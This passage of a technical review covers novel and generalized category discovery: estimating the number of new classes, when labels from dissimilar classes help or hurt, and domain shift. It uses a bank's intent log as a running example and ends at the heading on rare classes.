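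## Estimating the number of new classes

A bank that hasn't sorted its log doesn't know how many new intents are in it. Yet almost all the scores so far come from experiments in which the system was given the true number. *SEAL* (2025), which presents a method for mixed image data, also uses the true number in its main experiments and notes that most of the literature does too. Mou and colleagues treat estimation as outside the scope of their work on KCOD, apart from one test.

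Giving each method the true number of new classes is reasonable, because k-means needs the number of clusters before it starts and a classifier needs an output for each class. If two methods used different estimates, their accuracies would depend on the estimates as well as on how well they group the data. But the published scores are then for an easier task than the bank's, since the bank doesn't know the number of new classes.

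The right number of new classes also depends on how fine the classes should be. Vaze and colleagues point out that the pictures in Stanford Cars could be labeled by manufacturer, model or variant, which would give three different counts. An estimator needs some evidence of the intended level of detail, and the labeled classes are usually the only evidence available.

### Known classes as probes

Deep transfer clustering comes with an estimator that treats some known classes as if they were new. In an ImageNet experiment with 882 labeled classes, Han and colleagues trained the encoder on 800 and kept 82 as probes. Most of the probes are anchors, whose images must stay with their own class during clustering. The others are validation classes, whose labels the algorithm uses only for scoring. It then takes these steps:

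1. Mix the probe images with the unlabeled ones.
2. Run semi-supervised k-means with 82 + K clusters, for every K from 0 to 100.
3. For each K, compute the accuracy on the validation classes and the silhouette coefficient on the unlabeled images.
4. Average the K with the best accuracy and the K with the best silhouette, and cluster again with that number.
5. Drop very small clusters of unlabeled images, such as those below 1% of the largest, and count the rest.

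The silhouette of one example is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the rest of its cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. With a = 2 and b = 5, the silhouette is 0.6.

For three sets of 30 new ImageNet classes, the estimates were 34, 31 and 32. For Omniglot alphabets of 20 to 47 characters, the estimates were off by 4.6 characters on average.

This estimator needs many labeled classes. In *Discovering New Intents with Deep Aligned Clustering*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) tested a BERT version on CLINC, which has 150 intents. The estimate was 94 when a quarter of the intents had labels and 131 when half did.

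### The count that best recovers the labeled classes

Vaze and colleagues use a simpler search. They run k-means on all the data, labeled and unlabeled, and compute clustering accuracy on the labeled examples alone. They take the k with the highest accuracy as the estimate.

Suppose embeddings are points on a line. One known intent has labeled queries at 0 and 3, and another has them at 10 and 12. Two new intents have only unlabeled queries, one at 22 and 24 and the other at 36 and 38.

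| k | Clusters with the lowest squared distances | Accuracy on labeled queries |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | {0, 3, 10, 12}, {22, 24}, {36, 38} | 50% |
| 4 | {0, 3}, {10, 12}, {22, 24}, {36, 38} | 100% |
| 5 | {0}, {3}, {10, 12}, {22, 24}, {36, 38} | 75% |

With three clusters, k-means puts both known intents in the same cluster, which can be matched to only one of them. With five, it splits the widest intent and puts one of that intent's queries in an unmatched cluster. The search therefore selects four clusters, and subtracting the two known intents leaves two new ones.

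Vaze and colleagues search for k between the number of known classes and 1,000 using Brent's algorithm, which looks for a peak with relatively few trials.

However, some mistakes don't lower the labeled accuracy, such as merging two new intents, since neither has labeled queries. The method works only if known classes start to merge or split at about the same k as new ones.

### Too many clusters, then fewer

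DeepAligned starts with a deliberately large number of clusters, K′, and counts those of at least average size:

K = Σᵢ 1[|Sᵢ| ≥ N/K′],

where |Sᵢ| is the size of cluster i and N the number of queries. With 60 queries and K′ = 6, the threshold is 10. If the clusters hold 16, 14, 12, 8, 6 and 4 queries, the estimate is 3. Zhang and colleagues assume that real intents form large, dense clusters and that small ones are leftovers, so a rare intent is likely to go uncounted.

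The starting number of clusters, K′, was set to twice the true number of intents, giving 300 for CLINC and 154 for Banking. The estimates were 122 and 66 with a quarter of the intents known, and 130 and 64 with half known. These are fairly close to the true counts of 150 and 77, but all four are also between 41% and 43% of K′. Often a little under half of the clusters reach the average size, so the rule may mostly be returning a fixed share of K′. In practice, a bank doesn't know the true number of intents, so it can't set K′ this way.

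*Discovering New Intents Using Latent Variables* (2022) also starts from twice the true number of classes, but keeps revising the count during training. Its final estimate for CLINC is 130, nearly the same as DeepAligned's 129 in the same comparison, while its estimate of 73 for Banking is clearly better than DeepAligned's 67.

### Splitting and merging during training

In *Learning Semi-supervised Gaussian Mixture Models for Generalized Category Discovery*, Zhao, Wen and Han (2023) argue that better embeddings lead to a more accurate class count, and vice versa. Their method, GPC, therefore alternates between improving the embeddings and estimating the count. It models the embeddings as a Gaussian mixture, a set of bell-shaped clusters with their own centers and spreads, and starts with 1.5 times as many clusters as known classes.

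K-means divides each cluster into two halves, and GPC makes the split permanent with probability min(1, H), where

H = N₁! h(Z₁) · N₂! h(Z₂) / (N! h(Z)).

N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the two parts Z₁ and Z₂, N is the size of the whole cluster Z, and h measures how well a single Gaussian fits a group. For ten examples split evenly, the ratio of factorials is 1/252, so the split is certain only if two Gaussians fit the data at least 252 times better than one. A similar test merges overlapping clusters.

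A contrastive loss then pulls each example toward the center of its cluster before the next round of splits and merges. On CUB, with 100 known species, this procedure started with 150 clusters and ended with 212, while the true number is 200.

### Cluster quality in a learned space

Standard measures of cluster quality, such as the silhouette, can also be used alone to estimate the number of new classes. They don't use the known classes when applied to raw data. Troisemaine, Reiffers-Masson and colleagues (2023), in *A Practical Approach to Novel Class Discovery in Tabular Data*, apply them to embeddings instead. Their encoder is trained to classify the known classes and to reconstruct every example, known or new, from its embedding. Reconstruction helps the embedding keep features that aren't needed to classify the known classes.

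Troisemaine and colleagues tested seven datasets with three to seven new classes each. In the learned space, the silhouette gave the right number on four datasets and was off by 0.7 on average. On the raw features, it was right on one dataset and off by 7.4 on average, mostly because it estimated 45 new classes instead of 7 on the letter dataset. The search for the best labeled accuracy, run in the learned space, was right on one dataset and off by 2.4 on average. The encoders had been tuned with the true number of new classes, which may make all the results in the learned space look better than they should. With only seven datasets, the differences between the measures were not statistically significant.

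### Errors on the standard image datasets

He and colleagues collected estimates of the total number of classes, known and new together. CMS counts classes by repeatedly merging similar clusters. The last row shows an adapted method that uses human judgments of whether two images belong to the same class. He and colleagues gave it labels for 0.1% of the possible pairs on the three fine-grained datasets and far fewer on the others.

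| | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 | CUB | Stanford Cars | FGVC-Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 100 | 100 | 200 | 196 | 100 |
| Labeled-accuracy search, DINO | 100 | 109 | 231 | 230 | – |
| GPC, DINO | 100 | 103 | 212 | 201 | – |
| CMS, DINO | 97 | 116 | 170 | 156 | 98 |
| Labeled-accuracy search, DINOv2 | 100 | 100 | 211 | 215 | 105 |
| Pair judgments, DINOv2 | 100 | 101 | 202 | 194 | 123 |

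A better backbone improves both the search and the grouping. No estimator is reliable on every dataset, though. The estimate from pair judgments is almost exact on birds and cars but 23 classes too high on aircraft.

Measuring error against the total number of classes understates the error in the number of new classes, because the number of known classes is given. An estimate of 231 bird species is 16% too high overall, but it implies 131 new species instead of 100. On Herbarium 19, the search by Vaze and colleagues estimated 520 species when there were 683. Since 341 were already known, this implies 179 new species instead of 342. Herbarium's uneven class sizes may partly explain the error, since Troisemaine and colleagues cite evidence that this search does worse on unbalanced data.

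### What a wrong count costs

Mou and colleagues used DeepAligned's rule to estimate the number of new intents in Banking and got 13, when the true number was 15. With the estimate instead of the true number, accuracy fell from 73.1% to 70.6% for KCOD, from 69.6% to 66.9% for DKT, and from 67.0% to 66.5% for DeepAligned.

With 15 equally large intents and 13 clusters, no system can score above 13/15, or 87%. The systems' scores fell by much less than 13 points, probably because they were already confusing some of the intents, and merging intents that a system can't separate barely lowers its score.

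Having too many clusters doesn't limit accuracy the way having too few does, because a system can leave the extra ones empty, though k-means does not. On 30 new ImageNet classes, the accuracy of k-means fell from 71.9% with the true number of clusters to 34.5% with 100, while NMI only fell from 0.71 to 0.67. The two pairwise methods from Hsu's group, which can leave outputs unused, lost less accuracy with 100 clusters. The older one fell from 73.8% to 65.2% and the newer one from 74.4% to 71.5%. Using the estimates from Han and colleagues raised them to 71.4% and 72.9%. Han and colleagues' own method, deep transfer clustering, lost less than one percentage point with those estimates, even though its encoder had 82 fewer classes to learn from.

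*Consistent Supervised-Unsupervised Alignment for Generalized Category Discovery* (2025) reports that underestimating the number of classes hurts its method's accuracy on new classes much more than overestimating it. The method therefore estimates the number every five passes through the data for the first 30 passes and keeps the largest estimate. Keeping the largest estimate would be risky for UNO, which lost 19 points when given three extra clusters in the experiment described earlier.

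Having to estimate the number of new classes can also change how methods compare. When Troisemaine and colleagues gave their methods the true number, their encoder followed by k-means averaged 77.3% and a tuned form of spectral clustering averaged 76.3%. With estimated numbers, the averages fell to 71.0% and 52.2%.

Errors may also accumulate when new classes keep arriving. *Continual Generalized Category Discovery* (2025) adds new CIFAR-100 classes in five batches and estimates the number in each batch with the silhouette score. This lowered overall accuracy by 5.7 points on average. After the last batch, accuracy was 74.9% on the older classes and 56.8% on the newest.

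### When known and new classes are not equally fine

Both the search for the best labeled accuracy and the method with probes assume that new classes are about as fine-grained as known ones. Vaze and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that the labels define the system of categories. Benchmarks largely satisfy it because experimenters hide some classes of a dataset that follows a single labeling scheme. We can therefore infer little from the errors reported above about how the methods perform when the assumption fails.

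A change to the example on the line shows one way the search can fail. Suppose the known intents stay where they were, but the queries for one new intent are at 22 and 23 and those for the other are at 24 and 25. With k = 3, k-means finds both known intents and puts all four new queries in one cluster, so labeled accuracy is 100%. With k = 4, separating the new intents would lower the sum of squared distances by 4, but splitting the known intent at 0 and 3 lowers it by 4.5, so k-means splits the known intent and labeled accuracy drops to 75%. The search therefore returns 3, which leaves room for one new intent instead of two. A bank with broad labels, such as "problem with a top-up", could miss narrow new intents for the same reason.

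If the new classes are broader than the known ones, the estimated count is too high. The search needs enough clusters to separate narrow known intents, such as failed and reversed top-ups, and with that many clusters k-means may split a broad new group about mortgages. But the higher count may be right if the bank wants its new intents to be as narrow as its old ones.

The silhouette and DeepAligned's rule depend less directly on this assumption, because the labels affect them mainly through the encoder. But they therefore also use less evidence about how finely the user wants the classes divided. Zhao and colleagues make a similar objection to counting clusters without any labels.

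*SEAL* uses classes at more than one level of detail. In a test without the true class counts, an existing estimator first estimated the number of fine classes. ChatGPT then proposed broader categories for the known classes, and the same estimator was used to estimate the number of broad classes. *SEAL* still outperformed earlier methods on Stanford Cars and CIFAR-100.

If staff will read the backlog and name its clusters anyway, it seems safer to choose a number somewhat above the estimate, provided the method tolerates surplus clusters. Staff will quickly notice two clusters that contain the same complaint and can merge them, whereas finding two narrow intents inside one cluster takes much more reading.

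## New classes that differ in meaning from the labeled ones

Suppose the bank starts selling mortgages. Its labeled queries are about cards and payments, and it now wants to group unlabeled queries about repayments, interest rates and house valuations. The labels may still help, but this is less likely than if the new queries were also about cards. In some experiments, labels from unrelated classes made the grouping worse.

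The further the new classes are in meaning from the labeled ones, the less a system can learn about them from the labels. New classes are also harder to separate when they are close in meaning to one another. For example, mortgage queries are far from labeled card queries, but they could still be easy to sort if customers ask about very different things.

### Banking is hard because its new intents are close together

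With 30% of the intents hidden, DKT scored 28 points lower on Banking than on CLINC and 17 points lower than on HWU64. Banking has only 23 new intents in this test and CLINC has 45, so the number of new intents can't explain the gap between those two. Mou and colleagues attribute Banking's lower scores to its fine-grained intents, which all concern one topic, while the other two datasets cover many. Banking should be the easiest of the three if closeness to the known intents mattered most.

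In their work on generalized intent discovery, Mou and colleagues also split CLINC, which has 15 intents per topic, in two ways. They chose the new intents at random in one version, so that known and new intents shared topics, and made whole topics new in the other. When 40% of the intents were new, the end-to-end method correctly classified 91.9% of new-intent queries with shared topics and 79.2% with separate topics. Even 79.2% is higher than the 72.3% on Banking, where the labeled and new intents came from the same topic.

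Mou and colleagues conclude that knowledge transfers more easily within a topic. But when whole topics are new, the new intents are farther in meaning from the labeled ones and also closer to each other. Each new intent shares its topic with 14 others, compared with an average of 5.5 in the random version. Part of the drop may come from the new intents being closer together.

*Integration of Old and New Knowledge for Generalized Intent Discovery* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to larger shares of new intents, where the crowding is almost the same in both versions. The table gives the end-to-end method's accuracy on new intents, in percent. The first two rows are from Mou and colleagues, and the rest are from Wei and colleagues. "Neighbors" is the average number of other new intents in the same topic.

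| Share of new intents | Accuracy, shared topics | Accuracy, separate topics | Neighbors, shared topics | Neighbors, separate topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95.3 | 87.4 | 2.7 | 14 |
| 40% | 91.9 | 79.2 | 5.5 | 14 |
| 60% | 87.2 | 80.8 | 8.4 | 14 |
| 80% | 74.8 | 84.4 | 11.2 | 14 |
| 90% | 53.9 | 76.0 | 12.6 | 14 |

At 80% and 90%, separate topics gave higher accuracy. They also gave higher accuracy with DPL, which adds contrastive learning to the end-to-end method, by about 8 points at both percentages. The shared version was easier only in Wei and colleagues' 60% experiment, although they describe it as the easier one.

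The distances between the known intents may explain the reversal. When 90% of the intents are new, only 15 have labels. If those 15 all come from one topic, the encoder has to learn fine distinctions to tell them apart. If they are spread over CLINC's ten topics, it can separate most of them by topic alone, which helps little in separating the 13 or 14 new intents within each topic. The particular topics probably matter too, because accuracy with separate topics rose as the share of new intents went from 60% to 80%, even though the task had fewer labels and more groups.

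Mou and colleagues also trained on one CLINC topic at a time and grouped queries from another by intent, using five topics. Transfer was good between similar topics, such as banking and credit cards. They measured similarity by clustering the new queries with an encoder trained on the known topic and computing the silhouette coefficient. A high silhouette went with high accuracy. But the silhouette can also be high because the new intents are very different from each other, so it isolates the distance between known and new intents only when the new topic stays the same.

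### The same new classes with different labels

A cleaner test keeps the new classes fixed and changes only the labeled ones. In *Supervised Knowledge May Hurt Novel Class Discovery Performance*, Li, Otholt and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark for this from 240 ImageNet classes. The classes are grouped into 30 superclasses, which are broader categories such as garments or insects, with eight classes in each.

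They divided the superclasses into two halves. From each superclass, they took six classes as labeled and two as new, so each half has 90 labeled and 30 new classes. Among the garments, for example, jeans and sarongs are labeled, while swimming trunks and miniskirts are new.

In a high-similarity split, the labeled and new classes come from the same half. In a low-similarity split, they come from different halves, so they share no superclass. A medium-similarity split uses 90 labeled classes drawn equally from both halves. Each of the two sets of new classes appears at all three similarity levels, which gives six splits.

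Lower similarity reduced accuracy most when the encoder had learned only from the labels. The accuracy of k-means on such an encoder's embeddings fell from 41.1% at high similarity to 23.3% at low similarity for the first set of new classes, and from 45.0% to 21.2% for the second. UNO, which also trains on the new images, fell from 83.9% to 77.2% on the first set and from 88.4% to 77.5% on the second. Accuracy did not always fall with similarity, as RankStats scored higher on the first set at low similarity (53.6%) than at medium similarity (50.3%).

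A smaller version with 40 labeled and 10 new CIFAR-100 classes showed the same contrast. On one set of new classes, k-means lost 23 points between high and low similarity, but UNO lost only 1.2.

### When labels lower accuracy

These results show that similar labeled classes are better than dissimilar ones, but they don't show whether dissimilar labels are better than no labels at all. To test this, Li and colleagues ran UNO on the new images alone, then added the labeled images without their labels, and finally used the labels as well. The table gives accuracy in percent.

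| New classes | Similarity | New images only | Labeled images added, labels unused | Labels used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | High | 70.5 | 79.6 | 83.9 |
| First set | Medium | 70.5 | 79.7 | 81.0 |
| First set | Low | 70.5 | 80.3 | 77.2 |
| Second set | High | 71.9 | 89.2 | 88.4 |
| Second set | Medium | 71.9 | 85.2 | 82.0 |
| Second set | Low | 71.9 | 85.3 | 77.5 |

In the low-similarity splits, using the labels lowered accuracy by 3.1 and 7.8 points. It raised accuracy by 4.3 points in the first high-similarity split but brought no clear gain in the second, where the 0.8-point difference was smaller than the variation between runs.

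The labeled data still helped overall. Even with dissimilar labels, UNO scored about 6 points higher than with the new images alone. The extra images improved the embedding, but using their labels reduced that benefit.

Li and colleagues suggest two reasons. The labels may favor a way of dividing images that conflicts with the new classes, or they may lead the encoder to discard details that matter only for the new classes. The same loss of detail hurt transfer on Banking.

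Similarity can't fully explain whether labels help, though. RankStats and NCL, a 2021 contrastive method, did worse with labels than without them on every ImageNet split, including the high-similarity ones. NCL lost 8 points on the second high-similarity split, compared with 4 on the first low-similarity one.

The versions with and without labels also differ in pre-training, which may be part of the explanation. UNO normally starts with an encoder trained on the labeled images and their labels. The label-free version instead trains its encoder with SwAV, a self-supervised method, for 800 passes over the labeled and new images together, so the encoder has already learned from the new images when discovery begins. This version then uses pseudo-labels in place of the true labels.

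When Li and colleagues started both versions from SwAV at low similarity, the label-free version led by only about 1 point. Switching from supervised to self-supervised pre-training added about 2 points on its own. The harm from using labels during discovery therefore seems small, but supervised pre-training also uses labels, so these results don't rule out harm from labels overall.

Labels also seem to help less when the system can already learn a good embedding without them. On CIFAR-100 with 50 new classes, labels lowered UNO's accuracy from 64.1% to 62.2%. In Sun and colleagues' experiment with the spectral loss, labels raised accuracy from 53.3% to 64.0%. Without labels, UNO was about 11 points more accurate than the spectral-loss method.

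### Transfer flow

Li and colleagues measure similarity with a quantity they call transfer flow. *A Closer Look at Novel Class Discovery from the Labeled Set* (Li, Otholt and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, calls it "transfer leakage". The idea is to train a classifier on the known classes, give it images from the new classes, and check whether the probabilities it assigns to the known classes differ from one new class to another.

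For new class c, let P_c be the distribution of these probability vectors and w_c the share of new images that belong to the class. Transfer flow is

T = Σ_{c≠c′} w_c w_c′ MMD²(P_c, P_c′).

MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far apart two distributions are. Its square is

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(u, u′)] + E[k(v, v′)] − 2E[k(u, v)],

where u and u′ are random draws from P, v and v′ are random draws from Q, and k is a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two vectors. The result is large when vectors from the same distribution are much more alike than vectors from different ones.

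Suppose the new classes are coyotes and zebras, in equal numbers. With the dot product as the kernel, MMD² is the squared distance between the two average probability vectors. The table uses invented averages for two choices of known classes.

| Known classes | Average for coyotes | Average for zebras | MMD² | Transfer flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs, horses | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
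| Buses, trucks | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The first classifier mostly labels coyotes "dog" and zebras "horse", so its output already separates the two animals, while the second gives nearly the same output for both. Transfer flow is half of MMD² here because two random images come from different classes half the time.

Li and colleagues use a Gaussian kernel, which compares whole distributions instead of averages. It would distinguish a class whose images all get probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 from one whose images each get either 1 and 0 or 0 and 1. With such a kernel, transfer flow is zero exactly when the known-class probabilities contain no information about the new classes.

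For the first set of new ImageNet classes, transfer flow was 0.71 at high similarity to the labeled classes, 0.54 at medium and 0.36 at low. For the second set it was 0.72, 0.50 and 0.33. Accuracy rose with transfer flow for k-means, NCL and UNO. The values have no absolute meaning because they depend on the kernel. On one pair of CIFAR-100 splits, a Gaussian kernel gave 0.62 and 0.28, while a Laplacian kernel gave 0.43 and 0.21.

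### Two new classes near the same known class

A new class can be close to a known class even when the labels don't help separate it from other new classes. If wolves and coyotes are both new and the classifier labels each of them "dog", the pair contributes almost nothing to transfer flow.

Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream*, derive this effect for a simple network. It has one hidden layer and takes a single training step on two known classes. The direction in which it learns is

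β = (1/n)(Σ_{x in class 1} x − Σ_{x in class 2} x),

where n is the number of training examples. If a new class has mean μ, the sign of β·μ shows which known class it resembles more, and the size shows how strongly.

For new classes with means μ₁ and μ₂, the main learned part of the similarity between their features is proportional to

(β·μ₁)(β·μ₂).

Training moves the two classes apart when the factors have opposite signs (2 and −3 give −6) and makes them more alike when the signs match (2 and 3 give 6). If either factor is 0, this term has no effect. Within a single new class, the product becomes (β·μ)², so the class gets tighter the more it resembles either known class.

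Labels for lost cards and failed payments might therefore help the bank separate queries about found cards from queries about failed top-ups. But they could also push queries about found cards and spare cards together, because both resemble queries about lost cards. This may partly explain why Banking is hard even though its known and new intents are close. However, the derivation covers only one training step, and a real encoder is trained for thousands.

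Yoo and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers on ImageNet and on photographs of cars, birds, clothes and other products, then used them to cluster images of unseen classes. In most cases, clustering worked better when the training classes came from the same domain as the unseen ones. Adding more training classes improved the results only when they were related to the unseen ones. Labeling more card queries would therefore probably help little with the bank's mortgage queries.

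### Deciding how far to trust the labels

The bank can't compute transfer flow for its log, because the formula requires the true new classes. Li and colleagues offer a substitute, pseudo transfer flow, which replaces the known-class probabilities with embeddings and the true classes with clusters, for example from k-means. They compute it for an encoder trained on the labels and for a self-supervised encoder. A higher value for the encoder trained on the labels indicates that the labels should be used.

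This picked the better version of UNO in all four splits where the two versions clearly differed. In the second low-similarity split, for instance, the self-supervised encoder scored 1.25 and the supervised one 0.96, and UNO did 7.8 points better without labels. In the other two splits, the versions performed about equally well.

Following this rule would give an average accuracy of 83.8% over the six splits, compared with 81.7% for always using the labels, as standard UNO does, and 83.2% for never using them. The advantage over never using the labels is only 0.6 points, and six splits are too few to show that it would hold elsewhere.

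An encoder could also get a high score by producing clearly separated clusters that are not the classes the user wants. For example, it could sort images neatly by background.

The second remedy is to use the labels in part. Li and colleagues start from SwAV and give each labeled image the target

α · true label + (1 − α) · pseudo-label.

With α = 0.25, the target for a labeled photograph of a dog is a quarter on "dog" and the rest on the clusters the system would have assigned without the label. At low similarity, accuracy was highest near this value, 2 to 3 points above the results for α = 0 and α = 1 and about 5 points above standard UNO. At high similarity, accuracy kept rising with α, and at medium similarity α made little difference.

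A small amount of supervision therefore helped even when the known classes were dissimilar to the new ones, but the right amount is hard to choose. Li and colleagues found the best α by scoring the new classes against their true labels, which the bank doesn't have. Pseudo transfer flow can only help the bank decide whether to use the known classes' labels at all. To choose α, the bank could have staff group a small sample of the mortgage queries and test a few values on it.

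### Larger backbones and other class hierarchies

All of Li and colleagues' results come from ResNet-18, a small network by current standards, trained only on the benchmark's images. The controlled comparison with and without labels also uses only one hierarchy, because on CIFAR-100 they ran the label-free version only with a random split.

That hierarchy groups classes by meaning, so classes in the same group don't always look alike. Its neckwear includes feather boas, necklaces and neck braces, and its tools include fountain pens and padlocks. A classifier trained on one kind of neckwear may learn little that helps it recognize another, while a class from an unrelated superclass may share useful shapes or textures.

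Sarkar, Kim and Sun (2025), in *How many classes do we need to see for novel class discovery?*, found that the effect of distance between new and known classes depends on the data. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18, already trained on ImageNet, on the known classes and then ran k-means. In simple computer-generated images, they defined classes by one property, such as a shape's position or orientation. Accuracy was higher when the new classes fell between known ones than when they fell outside the known range.

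On the bird species of CUB, by contrast, choosing new species from the same families as the known ones made no consistent difference. Birds from different families still have beaks, wings and plumage, so they may have been too similar for the choice to matter. Sarkar and colleagues also tried the larger ResNet-50 on the computer-generated images, but it did not consistently improve transfer.

The effect of distance also persists with a better pre-trained backbone. In *Few-shot Novel Category Discovery* (2025), Li, Wang and Zhang trained a DINO vision transformer on one dataset and tested it on another, with a few labeled examples of some test classes. After training on cars, hierarchical clustering reached 33.4% accuracy on bird species that had no labeled examples, compared with about 56% after training on other birds. Accuracy fell only slightly when the model was trained on one of these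 specialized datasets and tested on the general photographs of ImageNet-100, or the reverse.

This experiment compares similar labels with dissimilar ones but does not test the case without labels. The closest evidence on the effect of having labels at all, with a modern backbone, is the CIFAR-100 experiment by Vaze and colleagues. Fine-tuning DINO with the supervised loss alone hurt performance on new classes, and adding the self-supervised loss more than made up for the drop. Labels can therefore still do harm with a modern backbone, and combining them with a label-free loss can still prevent it.

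It is harder to tell whether labels from dissimilar classes help a strong backbone. A better backbone has less to learn from the labels, but training only its last layers limits how much detail it can lose. A direct test would run Li and colleagues' six splits on DINOv2 with and without labels, keeping the pre-training and trainable layers the same.

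## Changes of domain, rare classes and other departures from benchmark conditions

Most benchmarks take all their data from one source, make the classes similar in size and provide the whole unlabeled set at once. A bank can't rely on these conditions. It may add a telephone line whose transcripts read differently from typed messages, and one new intent may be a hundred times as common as another. Some customers also need an answer before the system has clustered the month's log.

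### When clusters form by style

Suppose the unlabeled images are photographs and sketches of coyotes and zebras. In the embedding, the two species are 1 unit apart, and photographs are 2 units from sketches. With one point for each of the four combinations, the sum of squared distances to the cluster centers is 4 when splitting by species and 1 when splitting by style. K-means with two clusters minimizes this sum, so it separates photographs from sketches.

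Labels help less here than in the earlier choice between color and shape. If every labeled animal image is a photograph, the labels give no evidence that style is irrelevant.

In *HILO*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2025) measured how much a change of domain hurts performance on two test sets. DomainNet has about 600,000 images of 345 classes in six domains (photographs, paintings, sketches, quick doodles, clip art and infographics). The labeled data are about 39,000 photographs from 172 classes, and the unlabeled data combine the remaining photographs with images from a second domain. The second test set, SSB-C, adds noise, blur, fog and similar corruptions to the images in CUB, Stanford Cars and FGVC-Aircraft.

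When the second domain was paintings, SimGCD grouped 61.3% of the photographs and 34.5% of the paintings correctly. When it was sketches, SimGCD grouped 16.4% of them correctly, and when it was doodles, 6.6%.

Unlabeled images from a new domain can also make images from the familiar domain harder to group. SimGCD's accuracy on photographs was 62.4% when the unlabeled data included sketches and 47.4% when they included doodles. On clean bird pictures, it scored 31.9% when the unlabeled data included corrupted pictures, about half the 60.3% it reaches on ordinary CUB. It scored 28.8% on the corrupted pictures, so comparing only these two scores would make the corruption look almost harmless. Some of the drop from 60.3% may come from the amount of unlabeled data, since the corrupted version of CUB has about 45,000 unlabeled images and only 1,500 labeled ones.

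Wang, Vaze and Han report accuracy by domain. If the scorer also matches clusters to classes separately for each domain, this can hide errors, just as matching known and new classes separately does. A system could group photographed dogs with sketched horses and photographed horses with sketched dogs, and still score 100% in both domains.

### Separating style from class

Wang, Vaze and Han's method, HiLo, extends SimGCD. It takes one vector, z_d, from the first layer of the vision transformer and another, z_s, from the last. Early layers mostly respond to low-level features such as texture, so z_d should represent style and z_s should represent class. HiLo is trained to make the two vectors independent.

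To measure dependence, a small network Φ receives a pair of vectors and estimates whether they come from the same image. The loss is

L = E_same[−log(1 + e^(−Φ))] − E_mixed[log(1 + e^Φ)],

where the first average covers pairs from the same image and the second covers pairs from different images. If Φ can always tell them apart, L approaches 0. If the vectors are independent, the best Φ can do is output 0 for every pair, which gives −2 log 2, or −1.39. Φ is trained to raise L and the encoder to lower it.

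HiLo also blends patches of different images with a method called PatchMix. If a labeled photograph of a dog supplies 80% of the relevant content, HiLo assigns 0.8 of the target to "dog" and spreads the remaining 0.2 evenly over all classes. During the first 80 of 200 training passes, it samples few or no images that seem to come from the new domain.

Separating the two vectors helped mainly on the familiar domain. Adding only this separation to SimGCD raised accuracy on photographs from 61.3% to 66.4%, but on paintings only from 34.5% to 35.6%. Delaying the introduction of the new domain gained 3.9 points on paintings and the adapted PatchMix gained 2.1, while the full method gained 7.6. Replacing HiLo's schedule with a general-purpose one lowered its accuracy on paintings to 34.7%, so the schedule seems to matter at least as much as the separation.

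Existing methods for domain shift don't solve the problem. Two of them together improved SimGCD by only 1.2 points on paintings. Such methods usually assume that both domains contain the same classes.

HiLo instead assumes that every domain has the same mix of classes, which Wang, Hu and Han (2026) state explicitly in the theoretical analysis in *Generalized Category Discovery under Domain Shifts*. If most sketches showed zebras and most photographs showed coyotes, an image's style would be evidence of its species, and making z_s independent of style would remove some of the information that separates the species.

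### Swapping styles

Feng and Ge (2025), in *Generalized Category Discovery under Domain Shift*, use the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. The strength of each wave (its amplitude) mostly carries style, and the position of each wave (its phase) mostly carries content. Their method, FREE, works in four steps:

1. Compare each unlabeled image's amplitudes with those of its three most similar labeled images, and use the scores to estimate whether it comes from the familiar domain.
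2. Give images from the familiar domain the low-frequency amplitudes of unfamiliar images that the classifier confidently assigns to the same class.
3. Within the unfamiliar domain, swap these amplitudes between two altered copies of the same image.
4. Train more often on classes that are spread out or close to other classes.

The second step adds information that the original labels don't provide. A labeled photograph of a dog keeps the label "dog" when it is given the coloring of a painting, so the network can learn that the new coloring doesn't change the class.

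The direction of the swap matters. When Feng and Ge swapped amplitudes at random, accuracy on paintings was 33.2%, slightly below SimGCD's. They suggest that giving an unfamiliar image a familiar style can distort its content, and there are no labels in that domain to correct the error. FREE reached 45.6%, or 43.5% when it chose which images to combine without using the predicted class.

Wang, Hu and Han have since extended HiLo in two ways. HLPrompt uses the newer DINOv3 backbone and adds learned patterns to the part of the image that shows the main object. VLPrompt uses CLIP, learns a text description for each class and trains the model to match images with these descriptions. The table gives percent accuracy, first on photographs and then on the second domain.

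| | Paintings | Sketches | Doodles | Clip art | Infographics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimGCD | 61.3 / 34.5 | 62.4 / 16.4 | 47.4 / 6.6 | 61.6 / 23.9 | 52.7 / 11.6 |
| HiLo | 64.4 / 42.1 | 63.3 / 19.4 | 58.6 / 7.4 | 63.8 / 27.7 | 64.2 / 13.7 |
| FREE | 67.7 / 45.6 | 67.8 / 22.5 | 61.4 / 8.9 | 66.4 / 29.3 | 68.1 / 16.1 |
| HLPrompt | 70.0 / 51.8 | 69.2 / 43.2 | 62.9 / 8.2 | 70.5 / 53.7 | 68.6 / 21.8 |
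| VLPrompt | 77.6 / 61.7 | 77.1 / 55.1 | 74.1 / 12.3 | 78.8 / 64.2 | 77.9 / 35.8 |

HiLo and FREE improve accuracy on both domains, but they hardly narrow the gap between domains on sketches. That gap is 46 points for SimGCD, 44 for HiLo and 45 for FREE. It shrinks to 26 points with HLPrompt and 22 with VLPrompt, but the backbones differ, so the reduction can't be credited entirely to the new training methods. Removing the loss that separates style from class lowers VLPrompt's accuracy on paintings by only half a point. On doodles, the gap grows with each newer method, from 41 points to 62.

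CLIP is less useful for corrupted pictures of similar classes. On corrupted aircraft pictures, VLPrompt scores 35.5% and HLPrompt 50.9%, compared with 22.3% for SimGCD. On the clean car pictures in this test, HLPrompt scores 67.5%. This is only 4 points below SimGCD's result with DINOv2 on ordinary Stanford Cars, although HLPrompt has the advantage of a newer backbone. On birds, the gap is 11 points.

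All these methods train on unlabeled images from the new domain. *HIDISC* (Rathore, Gupta and Banerjee, 2025) addresses the harder task of discovering classes in a domain that was absent from training.

### Rare classes

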